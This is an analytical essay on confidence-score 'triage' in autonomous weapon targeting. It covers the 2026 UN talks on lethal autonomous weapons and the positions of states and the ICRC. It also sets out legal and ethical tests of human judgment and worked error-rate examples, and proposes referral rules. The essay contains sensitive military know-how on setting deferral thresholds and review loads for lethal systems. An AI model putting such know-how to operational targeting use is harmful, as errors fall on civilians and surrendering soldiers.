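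Even the July draft set no numerical limits. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supported the draft's requirement that a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions be "adequately predictable and reliable". During the debate, the ICRC pointed out that the measures on control contained no specific thresholds, not even a maximum area or duration. A minimum confidence score would have been far more specific than anything the group was discussing.

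### Which schemes the text covers

The elements concern lethal autonomous weapon systems, which the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) described as systems that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Before the final adoption, In den Bosch put on record how the group understood the revised description in paragraph 25. According to a United Nations transcript, the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description, regardless of the system's purpose or main function.

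Engagement triage therefore fits the description, and so does a system that attacks when nobody answers a referral. The US directive classifies both the same way.

In den Bosch also explained an exclusion for a "specific group of targets", which covers a grouping that the personnel themselves have determined, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of targets and the system decides which objects within it to attack, the system remains an autonomous weapon. This closely matches the US directive's distinction between one formation of tanks and a model of tank.

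Identification triage seems to fall outside the description, since an officer approves each target. Delegations also debated whether the exclusion should depend on the moment of engagement. In a session transcribed by the United Nations, one delegation argued that it should depend on who determines the target, because a person who has chosen a specific target has already made the critical judgment. On that view, an officer who approves a strike on a particular truck keeps the weapon outside the description even if the missile arrives ten minutes later. This argument depends on the approval being a real judgment. The text would apply no special test to a hasty approval, which would have to be assessed under Article 57.

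The hardest question for engagement triage is whether human judgment before launch is enough. Ireland proposed that people should be able to give effect to their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this would amount to constant human control and contradict the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of an air defence system facing a threat seconds away, when a person could not intervene meaningfully.

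Singapore's example is sound for air defence, but it is less convincing for a drone that searches a road for an hour, because a commander has time to call the drone back. Canada took a middle position, saying that control may be direct or indirect and may come before or during an attack, depending on the context. Bangladesh warned that indirect control must not reduce human involvement to something remote or procedural.

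The ICRC's version is the easiest to apply. It argued that IHL requires users to be able to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. A commander could meet this test by sending a drone for 20 minutes over a road with no civilian traffic, but could fail it by using the same confidence threshold in a town at market time.

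### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The expert group left the next step to the Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. The parties could not agree to negotiate a treaty. They gave the group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Anews reported that the group is also to recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should become a binding protocol.

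*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within one year. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared on the screen, and during the night it was reduced to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

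At about 2 a.m. the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and by 3:30 both had been removed. Løvold's account of who objected to what should be treated with some caution, because he wants a treaty and much of this happened in private. The final wording supports his main point that the parties settled for less than the majority wanted.

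Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, was more positive. Anews quoted her as calling the mandate a "significant achievement" and saying that the path to a binding instrument was still open. But the convention works by consensus, so any party can block a binding protocol in 2028. Until states agree on further rules, the binding rules on triage are those of existing IHL.

### Who wants what

The United States opposes fixed formulas about control. In 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the US delegation objected that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term and not a requirement of IHL, and that states interpret such terms differently. It wanted the group to spell out the core requirements of existing law and specific measures that help implement them. In its 2018 working paper, the US had likewise rejected a single level of human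 judgment for every weapon.

The US objection has some merit, since any government could claim to comply with a phrase that every government reads differently. But the Pentagon's own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has the same weakness. Measures such as a time limit or a ban on certain targets would be easier to check than either phrase.

Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions on these weapons. It called human control an important element in complying with the law, but wanted to leave the "specific forms and methods" to each state. A government could then describe any threshold as its chosen method of control, and other states would have no agreed standard for objecting. Russia also argued that such weapons have great advantages and can reduce the harm in war. That could be true of a well-tested system,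 but Russia gave no figures in its statement.

More states now want to negotiate. Brazil spoke for 42 of them in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70, and it counted more than 95 supporters of a treaty at the Review Conference. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. These counts measure slightly different commitments. They show broad support for negotiating but give much less information about what states think a treaty should contain.

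In its September statement, for example, Austria insisted that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons and called for a protocol to separate acceptable from unacceptable uses. It did not say whether an attack based on a confidence score would be acceptable. States that were ready to negotiate from the group's draft had accepted a starting point that did not ban weapons that target people, though some may want to add a ban.

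In its working paper, the ICRC proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, or whose target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons". It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations against wounded or surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. It also warns that police forces and criminals could acquire them.

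The ICRC would restrict the objects that autonomous weapons may target to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. It contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries troops temporarily and returns to civilian use before the strike. The restriction fits target recognition well, because software can recognise a vehicle's appearance more easily than its current use. It would rule out engagement triage against pick-ups, however high they score. But it would not protect an army truck carrying wounded soldiers, because the truck would still look like a military vehicle.

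Stop Killer Robots also calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those that humans cannot meaningfully control. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) gives accountability as one reason, arguing that meaningful responsibility requires meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch also wants a ban on targeting people, but told the group that such changes could wait for negotiations, apparently to avoid losing the text already proposed.

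The table applies these positions to triage. None of the documents mentions a deferral threshold. "Stated" means the document rules directly on autonomous weapons of that kind, and "inferred" means the verdict follows only from its general principles.

| Position | Identification triage, vehicles | Identification triage, people | Engagement triage, vehicles | Engagement triage, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
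| United States | Allowed with limits (inferred) | Allowed with limits (inferred) | Allowed with limits (inferred) | Allowed with limits (inferred) |
| Russia | Allowed with limits (inferred) | Allowed with limits (inferred) | Allowed with limits (inferred) | Allowed with limits (inferred) |
| States seeking a treaty | Unclear (inferred) | Unclear (inferred) | Allowed with limits (inferred) | Unclear (inferred) |
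| ICRC | Allowed with limits (inferred) | Allowed with limits (inferred) | Allowed with limits, only if military by nature (inferred) | Prohibited (stated) |
| Stop Killer Robots | Unclear (inferred) | Unclear (inferred) | Unclear (inferred) | Prohibited (stated) |

The limits in the US and Russian rows come from existing law. Both governments accept that IHL applies to these weapons, so neither position permits an attack on a doubtful target merely because its score passed a threshold.

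The verdicts on identification triage are the least certain. The UN talks concern weapons that attack without a person's approval, so most delegations had no reason to discuss an officer who approves a label that nobody has checked. The ICRC's verdict is based on its general account of IHL, which would require the officer's side to verify the target as far as feasible. Stop Killer Robots' verdict would depend largely on whether the officer had enough time and information for meaningful control.

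The two stated prohibitions do not depend on accuracy. Under the ICRC's wording, a profile for "soldier" would fall under the ban whether the confidence threshold was 0.90 or 0.9999. A profile for "tank" would fall outside the ban, even though a tank has a crew, because the profile represents the vehicle.

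## Whether judgment in setting the threshold is enough

The US directive and the UN text both leave room for the view that nobody has to judge each target separately. A supporter of triage can build an argument on that view:

1. The requirement of human judgment covers the use of force as a whole, not each target.
2. A commander who sets the deferral threshold knowing the error rates exercises judgment over the force used.
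3. Low confidence marks the cases in which further human judgment is worth most.

The supporter therefore concludes that triage provides enough human judgment. Defending engagement triage requires the whole argument, because no one approves the high-scoring targets. For identification triage, the supporter only has to justify skipping the check of the label, since an officer still authorises each strike.

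Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Knowing where an operator's attention is most useful helps a unit allocate a fixed amount of it well, but that amount may still be too small. In the worked example, the operator's 100 reviews did the most good among the lowest scores, yet 18 wrong labels passed without anyone seeing them. Whether those 18 are acceptable depends on what the commander knew and decided about them, so the argument depends mostly on the premise about the commander.

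### Judging force as a whole

The directive's phrase "the use of force" fits the premise that the requirement covers force as a whole. Deveraux (2026), in a US Army War College monograph, urges the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgment throughout the engagement process rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. Under this approach, the choices of area, target classes and threshold all count as judgment.

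Blaze Media's *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare* (2026), an opinion column, cites as a precedent the "weapons control statuses" that commanders already set. Under "weapons hold", a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", it may engage only targets it has positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons free", it may engage any target it has not positively identified as friendly. According to the column, the controlling judgment lies in the commander's choice of status, since soldiers don't ask permission for each shot.

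But a gunner under "weapons tight" still has to identify the aircraft before firing. The commander has passed the decision to a person who looks at the target, while engagement triage passes it to software. The column also recommends keeping "weapons hold", with a person authorising each engagement, for crowded cities. It would allow the looser statuses where there is little civilian traffic, as in the Taiwan Strait.

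Radar-seeking missiles are a closer precedent. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, describes them in Schneider's interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A pilot who believes there is an enemy radar ahead launches the missile, which later switches on its seeker and destroys the radar it detects. No one controls it after launch, even if the radar turns out to be on the roof of a school. But the pilot has a particular radar in mind, while a commander who sends a drone to search a road for anything that looks like a tank may not be thinking of any particular tank.

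Peter Asaro, a philosopher who has long argued for a ban on autonomous weapons, does not think judgment in setting the threshold is enough. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) reports his view that a human operator must take a "near-time decision" to start each individual attack. The best legal reason for this requirement is that proportionality depends on the situation. Even Schmitt and Thurnher, who defend autonomous weapons, accept in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that weighing military advantage generally requires case-by-case decisions. Destroying a headquarters is worth more early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat, and destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops is worth more than destroying one far behind the front.

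Schmitt and Thurnher answer that a person can make such decisions in advance. A commander might set the maximum expected harm at one civilian per tank, a limit they consider generally reasonable in intense fighting. If at some point destroying a tank would not justify a civilian death, the commander doesn't send that weapon. Later systems might let the commander change the limit during the mission.

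This answer works only if the weapon has a limit on expected civilian harm and can estimate that harm well enough to apply it. A deferral threshold limits doubt about the target's class but does not account for harm to bystanders. So although the premise may be a fair reading of the directive, a scheme that relies on it needs at least this second limit to begin to meet the legal requirements for each attack.

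### What the commander has to know

Schmitt and Thurnher also give the best defence of the premise about the commander. They argue that autonomous weapons leave the subjective decisions to people and only change when people make them. Someone decides how much doubt is acceptable and turns that decision into numbers, which act as "shut-down criteria" that determine when the weapon disengages or requests operator input. The decisive moment comes when a commander sends the weapon into battle. To make that decision, the commander has to understand the values programmed into the weapon as well as its range and firepower.

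Exercising judgment in setting the threshold demands a lot. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) holds that operators have control only if they know that a system is reliable and suits the context. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven repeat Dan Saxon's list of what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. It includes whether the weapon can comply with the law where it would be used, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, whether staff could deactivate it at once, and how well its operators are trained.

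Even a commander who understands all this may have the wrong error rate by the afternoon if targets have become rarer since the morning. The commander did make a judgment when setting the threshold, but it was based on conditions that have since changed.

Schmitt and Thurnher accept that the longer it has been since a person last programmed the weapon, the greater the risk of results the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes. The judgment in a threshold therefore goes out of date. A commander could allow for this by writing down when the threshold expires, for example after an hour, at the edge of a town or when the share of targets falls below a stated level. *Meaningful Human Command* similarly proposes "advance control directives", which people draw up before they deploy an autonomous system so that it is clear who is responsible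 for what the system does.

So the premise can be true, but only of a well-informed commander and only for a limited time. A commander who merely accepts the manufacturer's default of 0.9 exercises very little judgment.

### Where judgment is worth most

Low scores do mark the cases in which the software is most likely to be wrong, provided the scores are in roughly the right order. But the value of a review depends on more than that:

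harm prevented by a review = chance that the label is wrong × chance that the operator catches it × harm of a wrong attack

Suppose an operator catches three in four wrong labels. The software labels an object in an empty desert as a tank, with a score of 0.80. A wrong attack there would do 10 units of harm, since at worst it would waste a missile and wreck an abandoned civilian truck. Reviewing this label prevents 0.20 × 0.75 × 10 = 1.5 units of harm on average. The software also labels an object beside a market as a tank, with a score of 0.97. A wrong attack there would do 200 units of harm, so reviewing that label prevents 0.03 × 0.75 × 200 = 4.5 units on average. A threshold of 0.90 sends only the desert label to the operator, even though reviewing the market label would prevent three times as much harm.

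Doubt in the legal sense also depends on more than the confidence score. For Schmitt and Thurnher, doubt bars an attack when it would make a reasonable attacker hesitate in the same circumstances. A reasonable attacker also considers the value of the target, the danger to friendly troops and whether there will be another chance to attack, so two targets with the same score can call for different decisions.

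A supporter can reply that every target at least has a score, while nobody has a reliable figure for the harm of each possible mistake. That is a good reason to make the score one ground for referral, but it doesn't justify making it the only one.

### Four test cases

The first of four test cases for the argument is a surrendering soldier whom the software scores at 0.99 as an enemy combatant. The label is correct, so the score gives no reason for a referral, and under engagement triage the weapon attacks. Raising the threshold to 0.98 would not prevent the attack. Knowing the error rates would not help the commander either, because a test that measures only whether the label "combatant" was right would count this soldier as a success. According to Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots*, Laurent Gisel of the ICRC said in August 2026 that one reason for concern about autonomous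 weapons is that a combatant can become protected by surrendering or being wounded.

Programmers could train the software to recognise raised hands. If it recognised nine surrenders in ten, the weapon would still attack one surrendering soldier in ten, and the commander would need to know that figure too. A human operator might also miss a surrender on a small screen, but an operator who notices one can stop the attack without needing a predefined class for what they saw.

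If a perfectly calibrated system is wrong once in 50 identifications and gives no indication of which one, it scores every target at 0.98. Any threshold up to 0.98 refers no targets for human review, and any higher threshold refers them all, so the threshold cannot sort the targets. Yet the commander knows the exact error rate from the score on the screen. *Normative Epistemology* helps explain what is still missing. In its example, an expert archer controls a shot partly by sensing the wind and waiting for a lull. The commander knows how often the system errs but has no comparable way to tell when an error is less likely.

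Armed forces already use missiles that sometimes miss, so a known failure rate can't by itself rule out a weapon. The commander has exercised real judgment about the risk of the whole mission, but whether that judgment is good depends on the alternatives. The operator in the earlier example caught 75% of wrong labels and rejected about 9% of correct ones. Checking 1,000 of these targets, that operator would stop 15 of the 20 wrong attacks, but also about 92 of the 980 correct ones. Leaving aside the operator's time, the check is worthwhile if the harm of a wrong attack is more than about six times the benefit of a correct one.

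Suppose two operators each receive the worked example's 1,000 targets, of which 54 are wrong. The first looks at every target for three seconds, which takes 50 minutes in total. The second looks only at the 3% with the lowest scores, for four minutes each, which takes 120 minutes. The second operator catches three in four of the 15 errors among those 30 cases, or about 11. Judging the operators by the share of targets that a person approved would still favor the first, by 100% to 3%.

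To match that, the first operator has to catch 21% of all the errors. Rejecting 21% of the targets at random would do it, but would also reject about 197 real ones. An operator who approves everything would catch none. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article about Ukraine, describes this danger as a human-in-the-loop safeguard that exists only in name once there are more targets than any operator can review.

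This is the best case for triage, though a short look has some value. Soldiers in the virtual reality experiment who took 3.3 seconds judged most of the clear figures correctly, and three seconds may be enough to notice a white flag. The second operator will miss every white flag among the other 97% of targets. A unit could combine the two approaches by giving every target a short look and the doubtful 3% four minutes each, which would take 170 minutes in total.

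Finally, suppose a commander sets the threshold at 0.9, accepting that about 18 of 900 unreviewed attacks will be wrong. During the battle, a staff officer facing a growing queue lowers it so that the system refers only 30 cases for review. The system now makes 970 unreviewed attacks, of which about 39 are wrong, so the error rate rises from 2% to 4%. The commander did not judge the force now in use. The staff officer did, provided he knew the new error rate and had the authority to accept it. If he only wanted to shorten the queue, or if the software had lowered the threshold by itself, then no one exercised judgment over that force.

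### Are people any better?

Supporters of autonomous weapons can object that all these cases compare software with an ideal. Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that robots could eventually behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers, though not perfectly. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when unsure of a target. Fear and anger don't affect it. It can combine more information than a soldier can, and do so faster. It also need not fall into "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe.

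Arkin supports this with a 2006 survey of US soldiers and marines in Iraq, in which about 10% reported mistreating non-combatants and 17% agreed with treating all non-combatants as insurgents. These figures cover misconduct and attitudes, but the relevant comparison for target recognition is how often soldiers misidentify targets.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes an honest misidentification. In 2009, Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight, when radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. A gunshot wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Because all the sources agreed, a confidence score based on them would probably have been high.

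Ramos reaches the opposite conclusion to Arkin's. He thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he wants a person to make the decision in ground combat, because "AI computes; it does not judge". He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. His story shows that human judgment can fail even when people are well trained and well equipped. It can't show whether people or software err more often, and it fits identification triage better than either extreme, provided the person who decides is told when the software is uncertain.

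Heller (2023) makes a related criticism, that opponents of autonomous weapons assume a human soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. This is a fair objection to anyone who compares real machines with an idealised soldier. But machines should also be judged by their actual abilities, and Arkin himself listed software that can tell combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems" still to solve. More than a decade later, the failures of recent radar classifiers on unfamiliar scenes suggest that the problem remains. Arkin also restricts the use of such weapons, for instance to high-intensity war between states and to specialised missions such as guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone.

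Schmitt and Thurnher make the accuracy argument in legal terms. They argue that if an autonomous weapon would do less harm to civilians than the available alternative, a ban puts those civilians at greater risk. The same legal rule forbids using the autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would do less harm, with the same chance of success and no significant risk to its operator.

For triage, the right comparison is usually between software alone and the same software with a person checking it. Software that outperforms a soldier can still do worse than the two together. For example, adding an operator to the system that is wrong once in 50 times would stop 15 of 20 wrong attacks, but it would also stop about 92 right ones. Whether a real check would do as well depends on how much people defer to the software's label.

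The number of attacks matters as well as their accuracy. If triage halves the error rate but lets a unit attack three times as many targets, wrong attacks rise by half. The political theorist Elke Schwarz considers this kind of effect in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2026). She would ask whether current practice is likely to lead to a more violent future, instead of how to make weapons legally compliant.

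### Responsibility and dignity

Two objections would remain even if the software were very accurate. One is that nobody may be responsible for its mistakes. Philosophers including Robert Sparrow have called this a responsibility gap, and Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn of a gap in which legal and moral responsibility do not coincide. Triage could widen the gap by making the operator answer for the referrals, the commander for the threshold and the engineers for the scores. If the software mistakes a farmer for a target with a confidence of 0.97 and he is killed, each of them can say that someone else was responsible.

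The commander's excuse is weak. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows the method is random and can't blame the coin. Likewise, a commander who accepts a 2% error rate is responsible for running that risk. Criminal responsibility is harder to establish, because it usually requires knowledge and intention, and the commander knew nothing about this farmer. But the law also rarely treats a soldier's honest mistake as a crime. People can still answer for a particular mistake, as Ramos did when he told his superior at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. A commander can do so only if the system records which threshold applied and who chose it.

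The other objection is that it is wrong to leave a decision about someone's life to a machine, however accurate. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, thinks the ethical case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit, and tries to ground the remaining objection in the respect that fighters owe their enemies as human beings. *Crimes of Dispassion* adds the historical argument that systematic violence was part of colonial warfare and genocide, and that there are limits on how far anyone should make killing systematic.

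Under engagement triage, a soldier who scores 0.80 gets four minutes of someone's attention before an attack, while one who scores 0.99 gets none, because he looks more like a typical soldier. That is odd if respect requires individual attention. But artillery crews give the people they kill no individual attention either, so much of modern warfare wouldn't meet that requirement, and neither would a three-second approval. The argument is also hard to limit to attacks on people in the open, since tanks have crews. It gives a reason to support the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people, but it doesn't explain very well where the ban should stop.

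### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a test for meaningful human control that does not require a person to approve each action. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, according to which people control their actions if the process behind those actions responds to reasons and is their own. They extend this theory from a single mind to a whole system of people and machines, and derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

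Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Whether a system meets this requirement depends on what it would do if the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a classifier that appeared to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow in the background. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was not tracking wolves even when its label was correct.

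Tracing requires that at least one person who helps design or use the system understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them accountable for its effects. That person doesn't have to be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver who can no longer steer is responsible for the crash because of an earlier decision to drink and drive. Similarly, the person who set a threshold can be responsible for a strike that results from it.

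The tracking condition fails for the surrendering soldier, because the system attacks him whether he is fighting or raising his hands. Referrals don't fix this, since the system refers a case only when it is unsure of his class. The system that is wrong once in 50 times does respond to the right facts most of the time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that some threshold of reliability has to count as good enough, but they don't set one. That system easily meets the tracing condition, as long as the commander understands what the 2% error rate means and accepts responsibility for it.

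In the case of the two operators, the conditions apply to the whole arrangement, including the people who planned it. An operator who has three seconds per target can hardly respond to the reasons against an attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar problem with pilots. A pilot should check before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will allow him to do what he ought to do. If he couldn't have known about a fault, responsibility goes back to the people who designed or maintained the aircraft. A commander who gives an operator 1,000 targets and 50 minutes is in a similar position to the designers and maintainers.

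When someone else lowers the threshold, tracing fails unless that person meets the condition. It can also fail when nobody changes the settings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume commanders will take care of its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. A triage scheme can easily create this split, since an engineer may know that scores are unreliable in towns while the commander knows only that the threshold is 0.9.

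The tracking condition is easier to satisfy where there are fewer reasons to respond to. A designer can keep a self-driving car under control by giving it a lane separate from cyclists. A commander can do the same by using engagement triage only against tanks in an area that civilians have left. Schmitt and Thurnher even say that a weapon unable to distinguish civilians from combatants could lawfully be used to attack a tank formation in a remote desert.

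Both conditions are necessary for control, but meeting them does not make the use of a weapon lawful or good. A commander who knowingly uses a defective weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both. They are also hard to test. *Meaningful human control* (2021), which set out to turn them into design requirements, noted that nobody had yet specified the general properties a system needs to meet them. It is therefore as unclear how much tracking is enough as it is how much judgment is "appropriate".

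### Changing the referral rules

Four changes to a triage scheme would answer some of these objections.

| Change | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Refer cases by stakes or legal doubt as well as score | The tank beside the market; the surrendering soldier, if the system refers every person | Mistakes in places where nothing seems to be at stake |
| Hold fire when nobody answers | Attacks on doubtful targets by default | Wrong labels above the threshold |
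| Set a minimum review time | Three-second approvals | Operators who wait without looking |
| Let only a named commander lower the threshold | Changes made to clear a queue | A commander who chooses badly |

Under referral by stakes, the system would use the formula to calculate the harm that a review prevents, and refer a case when that harm exceeds the value of the operator's time, whatever the score. Legal doubt can also trigger referral separately. After a report that the enemy is moving its wounded by truck, the system could refer every truck for the rest of the day. Schmitt and Thurnher foresee a version of this in weapons that a commander could adjust remotely after reports of displaced civilians in the area.

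This rule gives the operator more work. Suppose 100 of the 900 high-scoring targets in the worked example are near civilians. Referring these as well doubles the referrals to 200 in 1,000. At 100 identifications an hour, that is 20 cases an hour for an operator who can review 15. The unit needs a second operator, or it can hold fire on doubtful targets of little military value without referring them. The rule also depends on current information about what is near the target. A list of protected sites that still showed the school in Minab as part of a military base would not have triggered a referral.

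Holding fire when nobody answers in time applies Arkin's point that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. Losing a drone that way is much less serious than killing a family. The argument doesn't cover a missile heading for a barracks, because holding fire would then risk other people's lives. For such cases, a commander could authorise the system in advance to fire if nobody answers, against missiles only and for a limited period.

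A minimum review time can do harm if the other rules stay the same, because operators may answer fewer referrals an hour. If the system attacks when nobody answers, a longer minimum means more attacks without review. If staff are allowed to lower the threshold, a longer minimum gives them a stronger reason to do so. A minimum therefore makes sense only if the system holds fire when nobody answers and staff can't lower the threshold.

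Letting only a named commander set the threshold makes responsibility much easier to trace, because one person has to know the error rates and answer for them. It can also cause delay when that person is out of contact. One compromise is to let anyone on the staff raise the threshold, which only adds referrals, but let only the commander lower it. Each change would be recorded with the number of additional errors expected. Raising the threshold is safe only if the system holds fire on referrals that nobody has time to review.

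None of these changes helps with the system that is wrong without warning once in 50 times, because neither its score nor its settings indicate when it is wrong. That system needs evidence from another source, such as a second sensor, or a person who checks everything. The changes also don't answer the argument from dignity, except by excluding people as targets.

Identification triage can be remedied with less work, because most identifications never lead to a proposed strike. A unit can skip the check when the software labels an object and require one when somebody wants to attack it. Suppose the software makes 450 high-scoring identifications an hour and officers consider strikes on one in ten. Checking a current image for two minutes in each of those 45 cases takes 90 minutes of work, which two officers can do within the hour. The other 405 labels remain unchecked, but nobody attacks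 based on them.
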